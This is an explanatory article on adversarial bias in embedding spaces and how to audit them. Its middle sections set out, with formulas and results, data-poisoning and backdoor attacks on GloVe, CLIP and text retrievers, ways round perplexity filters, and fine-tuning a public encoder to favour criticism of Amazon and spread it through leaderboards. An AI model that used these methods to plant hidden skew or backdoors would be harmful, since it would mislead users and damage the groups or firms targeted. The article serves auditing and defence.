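# Adversarial bias in embedding models and how to audit embedding spaces for skew

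## What is an embedding space, and when is it skewed?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text, an image or a sound. An embedding model, or encoder, computes the vector and is trained to give similar vectors to inputs with similar meanings. Each vector gives the coordinates of a point in the embedding space, where a question about tax returns should lie close to a page of tax guidance and far from a recipe. Search engines, recommenders and chatbots that look up documents treat closeness in this space as similarity in meaning.

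Adversarial bias in such a space is skew that someone introduced on purpose. An attacker might place a firm closer to praise than its record warrants, or an ethnic group closer to blame. Encoders also learn skew from ordinary text without an attacker, and the two kinds can look alike.

### From text to vector

Older models such as word2vec and GloVe assign one fixed vector to each word. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of the resulting geometry: "France" lies near "Austria" and "Italy", and the vector from "England" to "London" is parallel to the one from "France" to "Paris". A word with several meanings still gets only one vector, so "conductor" has the same vector whether the text concerns trains or orchestras, and "smith" mixes a trade with a surname. Garg and colleagues dropped both words from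 their statistical tests of occupations for this reason.

Sentence and document encoders turn a whole passage into a single vector. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) traces their development from SBERT (2019) and SimCSE (2021) to later models built on large language models. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from Google. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. Twenty-four neural network layers then adjust each token's vector based on all the others, so "conductor" can get different vectors beside "orchestra" and beside "ticket". The model then averages the token vectors, converts the average into 768 numbers and scales the result to length 1. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same averaging step in a model that returns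 3,072 numbers.

In a word model, a group's name has one position, which an auditor can look up. In a sentence encoder, the position depends on the sentence around the name, so bias may show up in one phrasing but not in another.

### Similarity, search and retrieval

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

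The top of the fraction multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, the bottom equals 1, so the result is just the top.

A search system embeds its documents in advance. When a query arrives, the system embeds it and returns the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. This is called nearest-neighbour search. Systems with large collections use approximate versions, which save time by not comparing the query with every document.

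Suppose a query is at (1, 0) and two documents, A and B, are at (0.80, 0.60) and (0.78, 0.626). All three vectors have a length of about 1, so each document's cosine similarity to the query is about equal to its first coordinate. A ranks first, with a similarity of 0.80 to B's 0.78. If A moves to (0.77, 0.638), its similarity drops to 0.77 and B ranks first. A has turned by less than three degrees, and the cosine between its old and new positions is about 0.999, so a direct comparison of the two versions would show almost no difference. The order changed because A's similarity fell by 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 gap between the documents. Gaps of that size or smaller are plausible where many documents are close to a query.

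The retriever does this ranking. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system gives a language model the user's question and the retriever's top few documents, and the model writes its answer with those documents in its context. The system leaves out lower-ranked documents. If the system in the example passes only one document to the model, moving A means the answer is based on B.

*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) states that any distortion in the embedding directly affects which information a search can find. It describes a skew that arises without an attacker. Some encoders give more weight to the opening of a long text, so on a scanned newspaper page with several unrelated articles, the later ones become hard to find.

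### How training arranges the space

Modern encoders get much of their geometry from contrastive training, the subject of a survey by Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*. Each training example contains a query q, a positive passage p⁺ that is relevant to it, and a set of negatives, passages that count as irrelevant. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the query and the positive move together while the query and the negatives move apart. A common measure of error is the InfoNCE loss:

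L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine. The formula converts each candidate's similarity to the query into a share of the total, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's share. The loss is near zero when the positive's share is close to 1. The temperature τ controls how sharply the shares respond to differences in similarity.

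In the two-document example, with A as the positive, B as the only negative and τ set to 0.1, the formula gives A a share of 55% and a loss of about 0.60. If the labels are swapped, the loss is about 0.80, and training pulls B toward the query and pushes A away, because the formula uses the labels whether or not they are true.

The choice of negatives also has a large effect. Using the other queries' positives in the same training batch takes the least effort. The model learns finer distinctions from "hard" negatives, which are passages that resemble a right answer but are not labeled relevant. Wischounig and colleagues compare results on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, using a score that rewards a high rank for the first relevant passage. The score was 0.261 with in-batch negatives, 0.299 with hard negatives that the developers picked in advance, and 0.330 with a method that kept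 finding new hard negatives during training.

Searching for hard negatives also mislabels some relevant passages as negatives. The survey cites an estimate that 70% of the top-ranked passages without a label were relevant, and training on those as negatives pushes them away from the queries they answer. These errors are accidental, but poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data or stored documents, can exploit the same sensitivity to the content of training examples.

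### Skew and its baselines

Skew is a systematic difference in how close a group or topic is to other content, measured against a stated baseline. A pattern of odd rankings across many queries may be skew, but a single odd ranking is not.

The baseline is needed because raw similarities mean little by themselves. Schechter Vera and colleagues note that embeddings often bunch into narrow cones, where even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.6 between a group's name and "crime" is therefore uninformative without other groups' scores for comparison. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) make the broader point that bias has meaning only relative to goals or references that someone has chosen.

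A skew score depends on the choice of baseline. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi of LinkedIn define skew in a result list as the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its desired share. In their example, the qualified pool is 40% men and the top 100 results include 20 men, so the skew is ln(0.20/0.40), or −0.69. They allow the desired share to come from a population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. The same list would score −0.92 if the company had promised an even split, and zero if men had made up 20% of the pool. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses a similar measure for image search and takes the image collection's own proportions as the baseline, so a lopsided collection can show no skew as long as the results are equally lopsided.

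The main candidates for a baseline when judging skew in embeddings are equal treatment, real-world frequencies and a trusted earlier model. An example from *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters* (Packer, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) shows how much these baselines can differ. A messaging app ranks suggested replies by cosine similarity. For the message "Did the engineer finish the project?", the encoder scores "Yes he did" higher than "Yes she did". Suppose the difference is 0.04.

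Equal treatment requires a gap of zero, so 0.04 counts as skew. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, apply this standard to freelancer profiles that differ only in gender wording. They find average shifts of under half a rank in English but up to 525 ranks in French, mostly far down the list. Equal treatment is easy to test because the auditor needs only pairs of texts, but it is sometimes the wrong standard. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 require a model to treat all groups alike. They object that some differences are real and relevant. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, and a system that ignores this misstates the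 law.

The engineer gap might be acceptable if judged by real-world frequencies, because most engineers are men. Garg and colleagues compared the gender associations of occupations in word2vec vectors with US census figures. Women's share of an occupation explained a little under half of the variation in these associations (r² = 0.46), and occupations with an even split showed no measurable association. When the researchers entered census shares and crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes into one regression, only the ratings remained a significant predictor, so the vectors matched stereotypes about jobs more closely than actual employment.

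In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that nine language models represented women as younger than men, although census data show no systematic age gap between the sexes in the US workforce.

Deciding which frequencies to use is difficult. In *Gender bias in machine learning*, Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) sort gender errors in machine translation by whether they match labour statistics and the text that models learn from. Making "the plumber" masculine matches both. Making "the doctor" masculine matches only the text, since women now outnumber men in the profession at the European level. Some errors match neither, and the likely cause is a failure in the algorithm. Choosing frequencies is harder for a company or a political topic, because there are seldom statistics on how much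 praise it deserves.

When a trusted earlier version of a model is available, an audit can measure skew as a change from that version. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński et al., 2026) scores how much nearer a group lies to positive sentences than to negative ones, in both the audited model and its unmodified parent. It then subtracts the parent's score from the audited model's: ΔB = B_aud − B_ref. A negative result means that the group has moved toward the negative sentences. Further training can rearrange the whole space, which makes raw coordinates from the two models hard to compare, so the method describes each sentence by its similarities to a fixed set of anchor sentences. The experiments tested the internal activations of large language models and did not include dedicated embedding models, but the subtraction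 works the same way for them.

If the parent also had a gap of 0.04, the engineer example scores zero on this baseline. This is useful to an auditor looking for tampering, because bias already present in the parent cancels out. However, a score of zero doesn't show that the parent was fair.

### Learned skew and planted skew

Much of the skew in encoders is unintentional. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that word2vec vectors built from news text carried gender stereotypes, and that word embeddings placed computer-science terms nearer to male names than to female ones. Maghool and Ceravolo trace ordinary bias to prejudice in society, the judgement of the people who select and label data, and technical limits. The newspaper-page problem is one of the technical limits. Models can probably also inherit skew from one another.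 EmbeddingGemma 2 is trained partly to match the vectors of the larger Gemini Embedding 2, so it could well pick up any skew in the larger model.

Planted skew is skew that someone deliberately produced by altering the data, the model or the documents. It differs from other skew in how it arose, and this difference may not be visible in the geometry. A firm's name may sit near "fraud" because reporters covered a real scandal or because a competitor seeded a training corpus with invented ones, and the vectors could be nearly the same either way. The useful test is whether the skew would exist if the same developers had built the same system without the interference. Sometimes part of it would, since an attacker can strengthen a stereotype that the model would have learned anyway.

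### Where tampering can happen

An attacker can tamper with the training data, the model's weights, or the document store, which is the collection of documents and embeddings that a retriever searches.

To tamper with training data, an attacker must get material into the corpus before training starts, for instance through web pages that a crawler will collect or entries in a shared dataset. The attacker needs no access to the model but has little control, because the developers choose the loss and the filters, and the tampering takes effect only after the next training run. If the attempt works, it changes the encoder itself, so the embeddings of both queries and documents that mention the target can shift in every system that adopts the model. In the two-document example, A moves because the encoder has learned a different association.

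An attacker who tampers with the weights needs the model file and a way to get the altered copy into use. An insider, a supplier, or someone who fine-tunes a public model and republishes it under a plausible name might have both. This attacker sets the training objective and can test the result before release. The tampering may move embeddings broadly, or only when an input contains a trigger, which is a chosen word or pattern. In the second case the model has a backdoor, and the embeddings of other texts can stay close to where the clean version put them. Stored document embeddings do not change until the operator recomputes them, so a swapped encoder at first moves only the query embeddings.

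The document store is the easiest part to attack, because an attacker can use any channel through which the system takes in text, such as a public page that it indexes, a wiki open to edits or a form for uploading CVs. The attacker adds a document C at (0.90, 0.436), which ranks first with a similarity of 0.90, while A and B stay where they were. If the retriever passes on two documents, the language model now gets C and A, but not B. Comparing the encoder with its parent would not reveal the attack, because the encoder has not changed.

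Someone with write access to the database can also delete documents or overwrite their stored vectors. Overwriting is easier to catch than the other attacks if the operator still has the text and a clean copy of the encoder, because embedding the document again gives a vector that doesn't match the stored one.

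## Can altered training data move a group or topic?

An attacker who can alter only the training data has to predict which text will move the group or topic as intended. Researchers can predict this best for static word vectors such as GloVe and word2vec, because those vectors depend almost entirely on how often words appear near each other.

### From a wanted move to wanted counts

*Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) predicted how changes to the training text would affect GloVe and word2vec vectors, then tested the prediction by retraining them on the altered text.

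GloVe training starts with counting. For each pair of words u and v, the program keeps a co-occurrence count C(u,v), which goes up whenever the two appear within a few words of each other. Adjacent words add 1 to the count, words two places apart add a half, and so on. Training then looks for two vectors per word, a word vector w and a context vector c, that satisfy

w_u · c_v + b_u + b_v ≈ log C(u,v)

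The b terms are learned numbers that correct for how common each word is. The finished embedding is the sum e = w + c, so the dot product of two embeddings splits into two parts:

e_u · e_v = (w_u · c_v + c_u · w_v) + (w_u · w_v + c_u · c_v)

The left bracket grows with the logarithm of the pair's own count. This is first-order proximity, which places "polar" near "bear" because the two words appear together. The right bracket seems to track second-order proximity, which is high when two words appear among the same other words. For example, "horrible" and "terrible" rarely appear together. When Schuster and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they co-occur with "horrible" in Wikipedia, "terrible" came 3,675th. Yet in a GloVe model of Wikipedia, "terrible" was one of the three words nearest to "horrible", with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

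Second-order proximity matters when auditing training text because a firm's name can move toward "fraud" even if no sentence contains both. This happens when the name often appears among the words that usually surround "fraud", so a search of the corpus for accusations against the firm would find nothing.

An attacker can't retrain the victim's model thousands of times to see what each sentence does, so Schuster and colleagues built a stand-in for closeness that needs only co-occurrence counts. It averages the pair's log count, corrected for word frequency and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the cosine between the two words' full rows of corrected counts. Across 250,000 word pairs, the stand-in had a moderate correlation of 0.56 with the real cosine similarities in GloVe, but the attacker only needs the two to move in the same direction.

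The attacker then picks a word s to move, a set P of words to bring it closer to and a set N of words to take it away from. The goal is to raise

J = [ Σ sim(s, p) − Σ sim(s, n) ] / (|P| + |N|)

where the first sum runs over P, the second over N, and sim is the stand-in. A search procedure finds the additions to s's counts that raise J most for the least text, and a final step produces short word sequences with those counts. The victim trains on the enlarged corpus as usual.

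Because of the logarithm, the same amount of added text changes rare pairings more than common ones. Suppose a firm's name has appeared near "fraud" 10 times and the attacker adds 250 more appearances. The log count rises by ln(260/10), or about 3.3. If the two had already appeared together 10,000 times, the same text would raise it by about 0.02.

Schuster and colleagues tested the method on 100 random pairs of fairly common words, trying to make one word in each pair a close neighbour of the other. They added a limited number of sequences, each at most 11 words long, to all of Wikipedia.

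| Embedding method | Limit on added sequences | Median rank before | Median rank after | Pairs in the top ten, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 |
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 |
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 |
| word2vec (CBOW) | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 25 |
| word2vec (CBOW) | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 35 |

The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact corpus. Planning the attack on a random tenth of Wikipedia worked about as well against GloVe as planning it on the whole. Guessing the wrong algorithm weakened the attack more. When text planned for skip-gram vectors was used against GloVe, the moved word had a median rank of 110, and only 11 of the 100 pairs were in the top ten.

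### CVs, company names and translations

Schuster and colleagues also measured what the moved vectors did to three kinds of software.

The first was a search engine for CVs that expands each query with the nearest neighbours of its words. The attacker puts a made-up string in a CV, where it could pass for a social media handle, and poisons the corpus so that the string becomes a neighbour of a sought-after term such as "iOS". The researchers tried 18 such terms on a collection of about 2,000 CVs. With GloVe, the string became the nearest neighbour of 17 of the terms, using an average of 661 added sequences. A smaller version of the attack used 211 on average and succeeded for 11 terms. When the attack succeeded and the engine added one neighbour per query word, the CV's median rank went from 88 to 1 for searches on the term alone and from 103 to 6 for full job titles.

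The name-recognition experiment comes closer to the case of a firm with an existing reputation. Named entity recognition software finds the names in a text and sorts them into categories such as companies, places and people. The researchers trained GloVe on about 45 million tweets and tried to push some 65 real company names away from other companies and toward places. For each name, they first allowed added text of up to half its existing number of appearances, with a cap of 5,000. A recogniser that relied on the embeddings alone then identified 1 of the names as a company, down from 5, and labelled 22 as places, up from 4. A recogniser that had other clues, such as spelling, dropped from 12 correct to 6. With a twentieth of that text, the attack had almost no effect.

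They also tried the reverse, making an invented company easier to recognise. They gave its vector to the real company names in the test. The recogniser with extra clues identified 7 of these names before the attack, 13 after 250 added sequences and 25 after 2,500. The paper gives the target words as place names in one passage and company names in a table, but only company names fit the stated aim.

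For translation, the researchers placed an invented English word close to a real target word in the embedding space, then used standard software to align the English space with Spanish, German and Italian ones. When the software translated the target word correctly, it gave the invented word the same translation in 72% of cases for Spanish, 51% for German and 58% for Italian. The attack did not alter the foreign-language vectors. The added text raised the target words' frequency by at most 3%, so a monitor looking for sudden jumps in the frequency of common words would have had little to detect.

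Invented words were the easiest to move because they have no earlier text to counteract the altered data. Moving a real company took roughly as much text as people had already written about it. None of the experiments tried to move a word for an ethnic or religious group, and such words are usually far more common than a company's name.

Because the added sequences are mostly ungrammatical, an operator can try to filter them out by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sentence's wording is according to a language model. Schuster and colleagues tested this on tweets with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Filtering out 80% of the attack text also removed 20% of the genuine tweets. A stricter filter that dropped half the corpus reduced the share of attacked words that reached the top ten from 95% to 25%.

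They then reworked the attack text to resemble ordinary language more closely, without using any knowledge of the filter's language model. The attack now needed an average of 81 sequences instead of 41, but 85% of the words still reached the top ten after the strict filter. To remove 80% of the reworked text, the operator would have had to discard 70% of the corpus, because genuine tweets are often odd too. Language models have improved greatly since then, which helps defenders filter text but also helps attackers write it.

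### Tracing a skew to its documents

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) investigated which documents caused a skew that GloVe had learned from ordinary text. They measured the skew with an association test that compares how close science words and arts words lie to male and female words. Vectors trained on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 scored 1.14, meaning that science words leaned male relative to arts words.

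They define the differential bias of a part p of the corpus as

Δ_p B = B(w) − B(w̃)

Here B is the test score, w is the set of vectors trained on the whole corpus, and w̃ is the set that training would produce without p. If an article has a positive differential bias, it adds to the skew, and removing it would lower the score.

Computing this directly would take one retraining per article. Brunet and colleagues used influence functions instead, a technique from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if its data changed slightly. Their version works like this:

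1. Train GloVe once on the full corpus. Each word's vector then sits near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient (the slope of the loss) is close to zero.
2. Subtract one article's co-occurrence counts from the total.
3. Take each word that appears both in the article and in the association test, and compute the gradient again with the reduced counts. It is no longer zero, because the old vector no longer fits best.
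4. Estimate how far away the new minimum is. This depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its slope: the same slope means a short distance in a sharply curved bowl and a long one in a shallow bowl.
5. Compute the test score with the estimated vectors and subtract it from the original score.

The fourth step uses the formula

w̃_i ≈ w_i − (1/V) H_i⁻¹ [∇L(X̃_i) − ∇L(X_i)]

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary, X_i and X̃_i are word i's counts before and after the subtraction, ∇L is the gradient and H_i is the matrix of curvatures, or Hessian. For the *Times* vectors, a Hessian over all the model's parameters would have about 86 million rows and as many columns. The researchers held the context vectors and the b terms fixed, which breaks the matrix into separate blocks of 200 by 200, one for each word. They could then score every article in the corpus.

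To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained. They used sets because the effect of a single article is too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Across two corpora and two association tests, the predicted and actual scores agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985. The predictions understated the change when a score reversed sign, but still ranked the sets correctly.

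Removing 1,000 well-chosen articles, or 0.07% of the *Times* corpus, reversed the sign of the 1.14 score. The same test gave a score of 0.96 on Simple English Wikipedia, a corpus of about 29,000 articles. Removing the ten articles that the method ranked highest cut that score by 40%, while removing the top ten from a simpler counting method cut it by 4%. Removing a random set of articles shifted a score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, compared with 38 of 40 for targeted sets.

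The articles that skewed GloVe also skewed word2vec, though less strongly. Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the skew in GloVe, under 1% of the corpus, and the word2vec score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors did as well as before on a standard word-analogy test, so an operator who checked only their general quality would have missed the change.

For most of the influential articles, the effect on the score makes sense once you read them. Obituaries of male astronomers raised the score, and an article about the obstacles women face in astronomy lowered it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms for them, which fits the explanation based on second-order proximity.

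Astronomy comes up so often because "astronomy" was the rarest of the science and arts words in the test. "Hers" was the rarest of the gendered words. Removing articles moved rare words the most. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far it shifted relative to the other test words. The test averages over eight words per set, so "hers" counts for as much as "she". Part of the reversal therefore comes from the metric. The removals moved a few rare words a long way, and the position of women relative to science in general probably changed less than the score suggests. Brunet and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this weakness to manipulate the score.

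The study also tested only the removal of documents. Whoever curates the corpus or sets its filters can remove documents, but an attacker who posts pages for a crawler to find can usually only add text. The results on removal don't carry over directly to insertion. Brunet and colleagues found that a related calculation, which estimates how the score responds to each individual count, breaks down when new text creates word pairs that the corpus never contained, because the gradient is undefined where a count is zero. Invented accusations against a firm would often create such pairs.

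### From word counts to contrastive encoders

The word-by-word shortcuts that worked for GloVe don't apply to a contrastive encoder, because it has no table of counts to edit and each training step adjusts weights used for every input. An attacker can still change the embedding space directly by adding false pairs to the training data, since the contrastive loss pulls them together as it does true pairs.

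Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how few false image-caption pairs an attacker needs to make a model misclassify a chosen picture. They used CLIP, an OpenAI design that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures from the web, so that each picture lands near its caption. The attacker adds copies of the chosen picture to the training data with captions that describe something else. With three false pairs among 3 million, the trained model put the picture in the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 40% of the time. With 15 among 15 million, it did so 20% of the time. As far as the researchers could tell, the poisoned models were no less accurate on other pictures.

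That result concerns a single picture. Training on a false pair can move the picture toward the caption or the caption toward the picture. Carlini and Terzis wanted only the picture to move, and they relied on one picture being easier to shift than a varied set of captions. An attacker who wants to move a whole topic has to shift the varied set, which is harder. Carlini and Terzis mention that they could also attack the text encoder, but they give no results.

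Yang, He and colleagues (2022) moved a topic in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned a public CLIP model on captioned photographs, to which they had added 125 pairs (0.08% of the data) that matched descriptions of sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. When they searched for pictures using descriptions of sheep that the model had not seen in training, an aeroplane appeared in the top ten results for 94% of them, compared with 20% for a baseline of randomly chosen descriptions. On a larger dataset, they used 1,420 pairs (about 0.24% of the data) to redirect boats to dogs. This worked less often, with a dog in the top ten for 52% of boat descriptions against a baseline of 12%. Ordinary image searches on the first dataset worked almost as well as before, with the right picture in the top ten 96.8% of the time instead of 97.1%.

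The model must have learned something about sheep in general from the false pairs, since the test used new descriptions. But fine-tuning on a small dataset gives each added pair more weight than it would have in a dataset of hundreds of millions. Sheep and boats are also much narrower topics than a nationality or a political party, and people say fewer contradictory things about them.

The most direct text-only evidence comes from *Whispers in Grammars* (2024), in which Long, Deng and colleagues poisoned the question-and-passage pairs used to train a retriever. The attack needs a trigger in the query and planted documents in the store, so it doesn't show that a topic moved for ordinary queries. It worked better when the training included hard negatives, which is relevant to how developers train encoders today.

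### Making groups easier to tell apart

In *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) targeted social groups by attacking encoders trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from any system built on their vectors. The attacker tries to make the vectors reveal as much about the attribute as possible by maximising the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

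Mutual information is hard to compute here, so Liu and colleagues maximised a simpler score for how well the two groups separate:

s = (μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ (S₀ + S₁)⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ₁)

The μ terms are the average vectors of the two groups, and the S terms describe the spread of each group around its average. The score is high when the averages are far apart relative to the spread. The attack changes some details of some training records, but not the labels or the sensitive attribute.

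The experiments used gender as the attribute in about 49,000 US census records and age in 1,000 German credit records. After the researchers altered 5% to 15% of the training data, a simple classifier could guess gender or age from the vectors with less error than before. This held for all four encoder types they tested.

These shares are far larger than the 0.08% that redirected the sheep descriptions in CLIP, and the attacker needs full knowledge of the victim's model. Liu and colleagues use tables of personal details and leave text and images to future work. The aim also differs from planting a skew. Pulling two groups apart makes it easier for a later system to discriminate between them, but it doesn't determine which group ends up nearer to praise and which nearer to blame.

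### A fixed number or a fixed share?

How hard it is to attack a large encoder depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. If it's a share, even 0.08% of a billion training pairs would be 800,000 false ones.

Some results suggest that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor in CLIP, and 300 poisoned images worked equally well whether the dataset held 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75 images, the backdoor weakened once the dataset grew past about a million pictures. Larger models were easier to attack. The backdoor never took hold in a model with 1 million parameters and always did in one with 30 million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of samples needed to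 plant a backdoor in a large language model is similarly independent of dataset size.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, derive a minimum share of the training records that an attacker must poison. In their analysis, each clean record pushes the model in its own direction, and the poisoned records have to outweigh the combined noise from those pushes.

The two findings may be compatible. A trigger rarely appears in ordinary data, so nothing else in the corpus counteracts the poisoned examples. A group or a well-known firm appears in many ordinary texts, and training on each of them moves its embedding back toward where it would have been. If so, moving a name should take more poisoned text when there is more genuine text about it, as seems to be the case for the company names in GloVe. A small firm or a new political topic would then be much easier to move than a large ethnic group. This is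 an inference from different kinds of model, and nobody appears to have tested it on a modern text encoder.

Getting material into a web-scale corpus looks feasible. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes earlier work showing that an attacker could take over expired image links in public datasets or edit Wikipedia briefly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines poisoning through comments on other people's web pages, which requires no control over any site. It also estimates how much of this material survives crawling and data cleaning, which earlier work had largely ignored. The paper studies the training data of language models, but embedding models built on language models could inherit whatever those models learned from it.

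### The missing experiment

It seems that no one has published an experiment that plants text about a social group, a firm or a political topic in a text encoder's web-scale training data and then measures where the encoder places that target for ordinary inputs. Recent work on related models has mostly had other aims. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) poisons up to about 0.5% of the pictures used to train an image encoder, so that pictures with a trigger fall into a chosen class. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) proposes a defence, but also assumes that the attacker wants either to misplace one particular picture or to plant a trigger. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacks CLIP's training through the captions. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual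 Property Protection* (2025) describes backdoor research on embedding models as still "in its early stage", and shifts in a whole topic have received less attention than backdoors.

The computing time required is probably one reason. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 10,000 hours of GPU time to measure their backdoor at three levels of poisoning, on a dataset that was already small by 2021 standards. A test on groups would also need several training runs per condition, because scores vary between runs even on the same data.

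An embedding model can almost certainly learn from web data to associate a group with an accusation. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that CLIP, when asked for pictures of a "terrorist" from a set of faces, returned mostly Middle Eastern men, without any attacker's involvement. It remains unclear how much planted material it would take to create or strengthen such an association against everything else in the corpus. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) gives the clearest demonstration of planted preferences in a text embedding model, but it doesn't answer this question because its attacker publishes the model and controls the fine-tuning as well as the data.

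## Can fine-tuning build in a preference about a named topic?

An attacker who publishes a model chooses all the examples for its last round of training, so those examples don't have to outweigh everything the web contains about a company. The resulting preference can depend on an ordinary name, so users set it off just by asking about the company, without a hidden trigger.

The main experiment comes from *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, by Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned bge-large-en-v1.5, a public embedding model, to rank documents critical of Amazon first when a query mentions the company. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples.

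### How the examples teach the preference

The researchers trained with the InfoNCE loss on triplets of a query, a positive and a set of negatives. For a query about Amazon, the positive was a critical answer. The negatives included unrelated documents and the normal answers to the same query.

Most of the effect comes from having the normal answers among the negatives. Suppose a query about warehouse safety at Amazon has a similarity of 0.80 to a favourable answer, 0.78 to a critical one and 0.30 to an unrelated page. With the critical answer as the positive and τ set to 0.1, its share is 45% and the loss is about 0.80, almost all of it due to the favourable answer. Both answers cover the same topic, so tone is the main difference the model can use to separate them.

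If the attacker left the favourable answer out, the critical one would already have a share of 99%, and training would change the model very little. Suri and colleagues also warn that a model trained without such negatives may retrieve any document with a negative tone, whether or not it answers the query.

A second risk for the attacker is that the preference spreads to similar companies. Queries about Amazon and eBay are similar, so a change that affects one is likely to affect the other. The researchers therefore added contrast examples, which put another company's name into the query and use the normal answer as the positive. The training data then contains near-identical queries in which only the company name determines whether the model should show the preference. Auditors use the same kind of counterfactual pairs to look for bias.

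The researchers also trained a version that favours documents containing a particular web address, whatever the query is about. The positive example was a normal answer with the address inserted. The negatives included the same answer without the address and the same answer with a different address, so that the model would learn to prefer that address and not links in general.

### How well it worked

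Suri and colleagues generated the poisoned data with Google's Gemma 3 language model. They made 750 triplets for the Amazon attack, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest, with no query appearing in both sets. The test collection combined 150,000 documents from a standard set of search benchmarks with the critical documents and neutral and favourable ones on the same subjects. An attempt counted as a success only if a critical document ranked first.

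The original model put a critical document first for 18.2% of the test queries, and the fine-tuned model did so for 97.7%. For the web-address version, trained with 2,000 triplets, the share rose from 18.5% to 93.5%.

In one example, a user asks about Amazon's safety standards for warehouse workers. The original model's top result praises the company's safety programmes, while the fine-tuned model's top result calls the standards lax. For a question about returning an item bought on Alibaba, both models retrieve the same document.

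The test queries were new to the model, so it had learned something about Amazon queries in general and had not just memorised a list. The test set was small (about 150 triplets), but chance can't explain a rise of almost 80 percentage points. If the same language model wrote the critical documents for both training and testing, the embedding model may partly have learned to prefer that language model's style of criticism. The experiment doesn't show whether the embedding model would also rank a critical newspaper report above a favourable one.

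The evidence that the effect stayed narrow is weaker. The Alibaba example fits that claim, but the study gives no success rate for queries about other companies.

A retriever can only promote documents in its store, and here the researchers added the criticism themselves. A large store of web pages would probably already contain plenty of criticism of Amazon, but someone attacking a small firm might have to plant documents as well as publish a model.

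### Leaderboards as a way to spread a model

The attacker still has to persuade people to use the altered model. Many developers choose an embedding model from a leaderboard such as MTEB (the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), which ranks models by their scores on standard tasks. In May 2025, bge-large-en-v1.5 ranked 57th of 208 models for retrieval. Suri and colleagues did not submit either of their altered models, but they calculated that the Amazon version would rank 26th and the web-address version 34th.

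The models rose in rank because the researchers had included the leaderboard's public test data in the training mix, and models tend to score well on tests they have already seen. Poisoning did not make them better at search, so the rise shows a weakness of public benchmarks. The exact size of the rise is uncertain, because an appendix reports a different climb for the same attack, from 23rd to 3rd, without explaining the difference.

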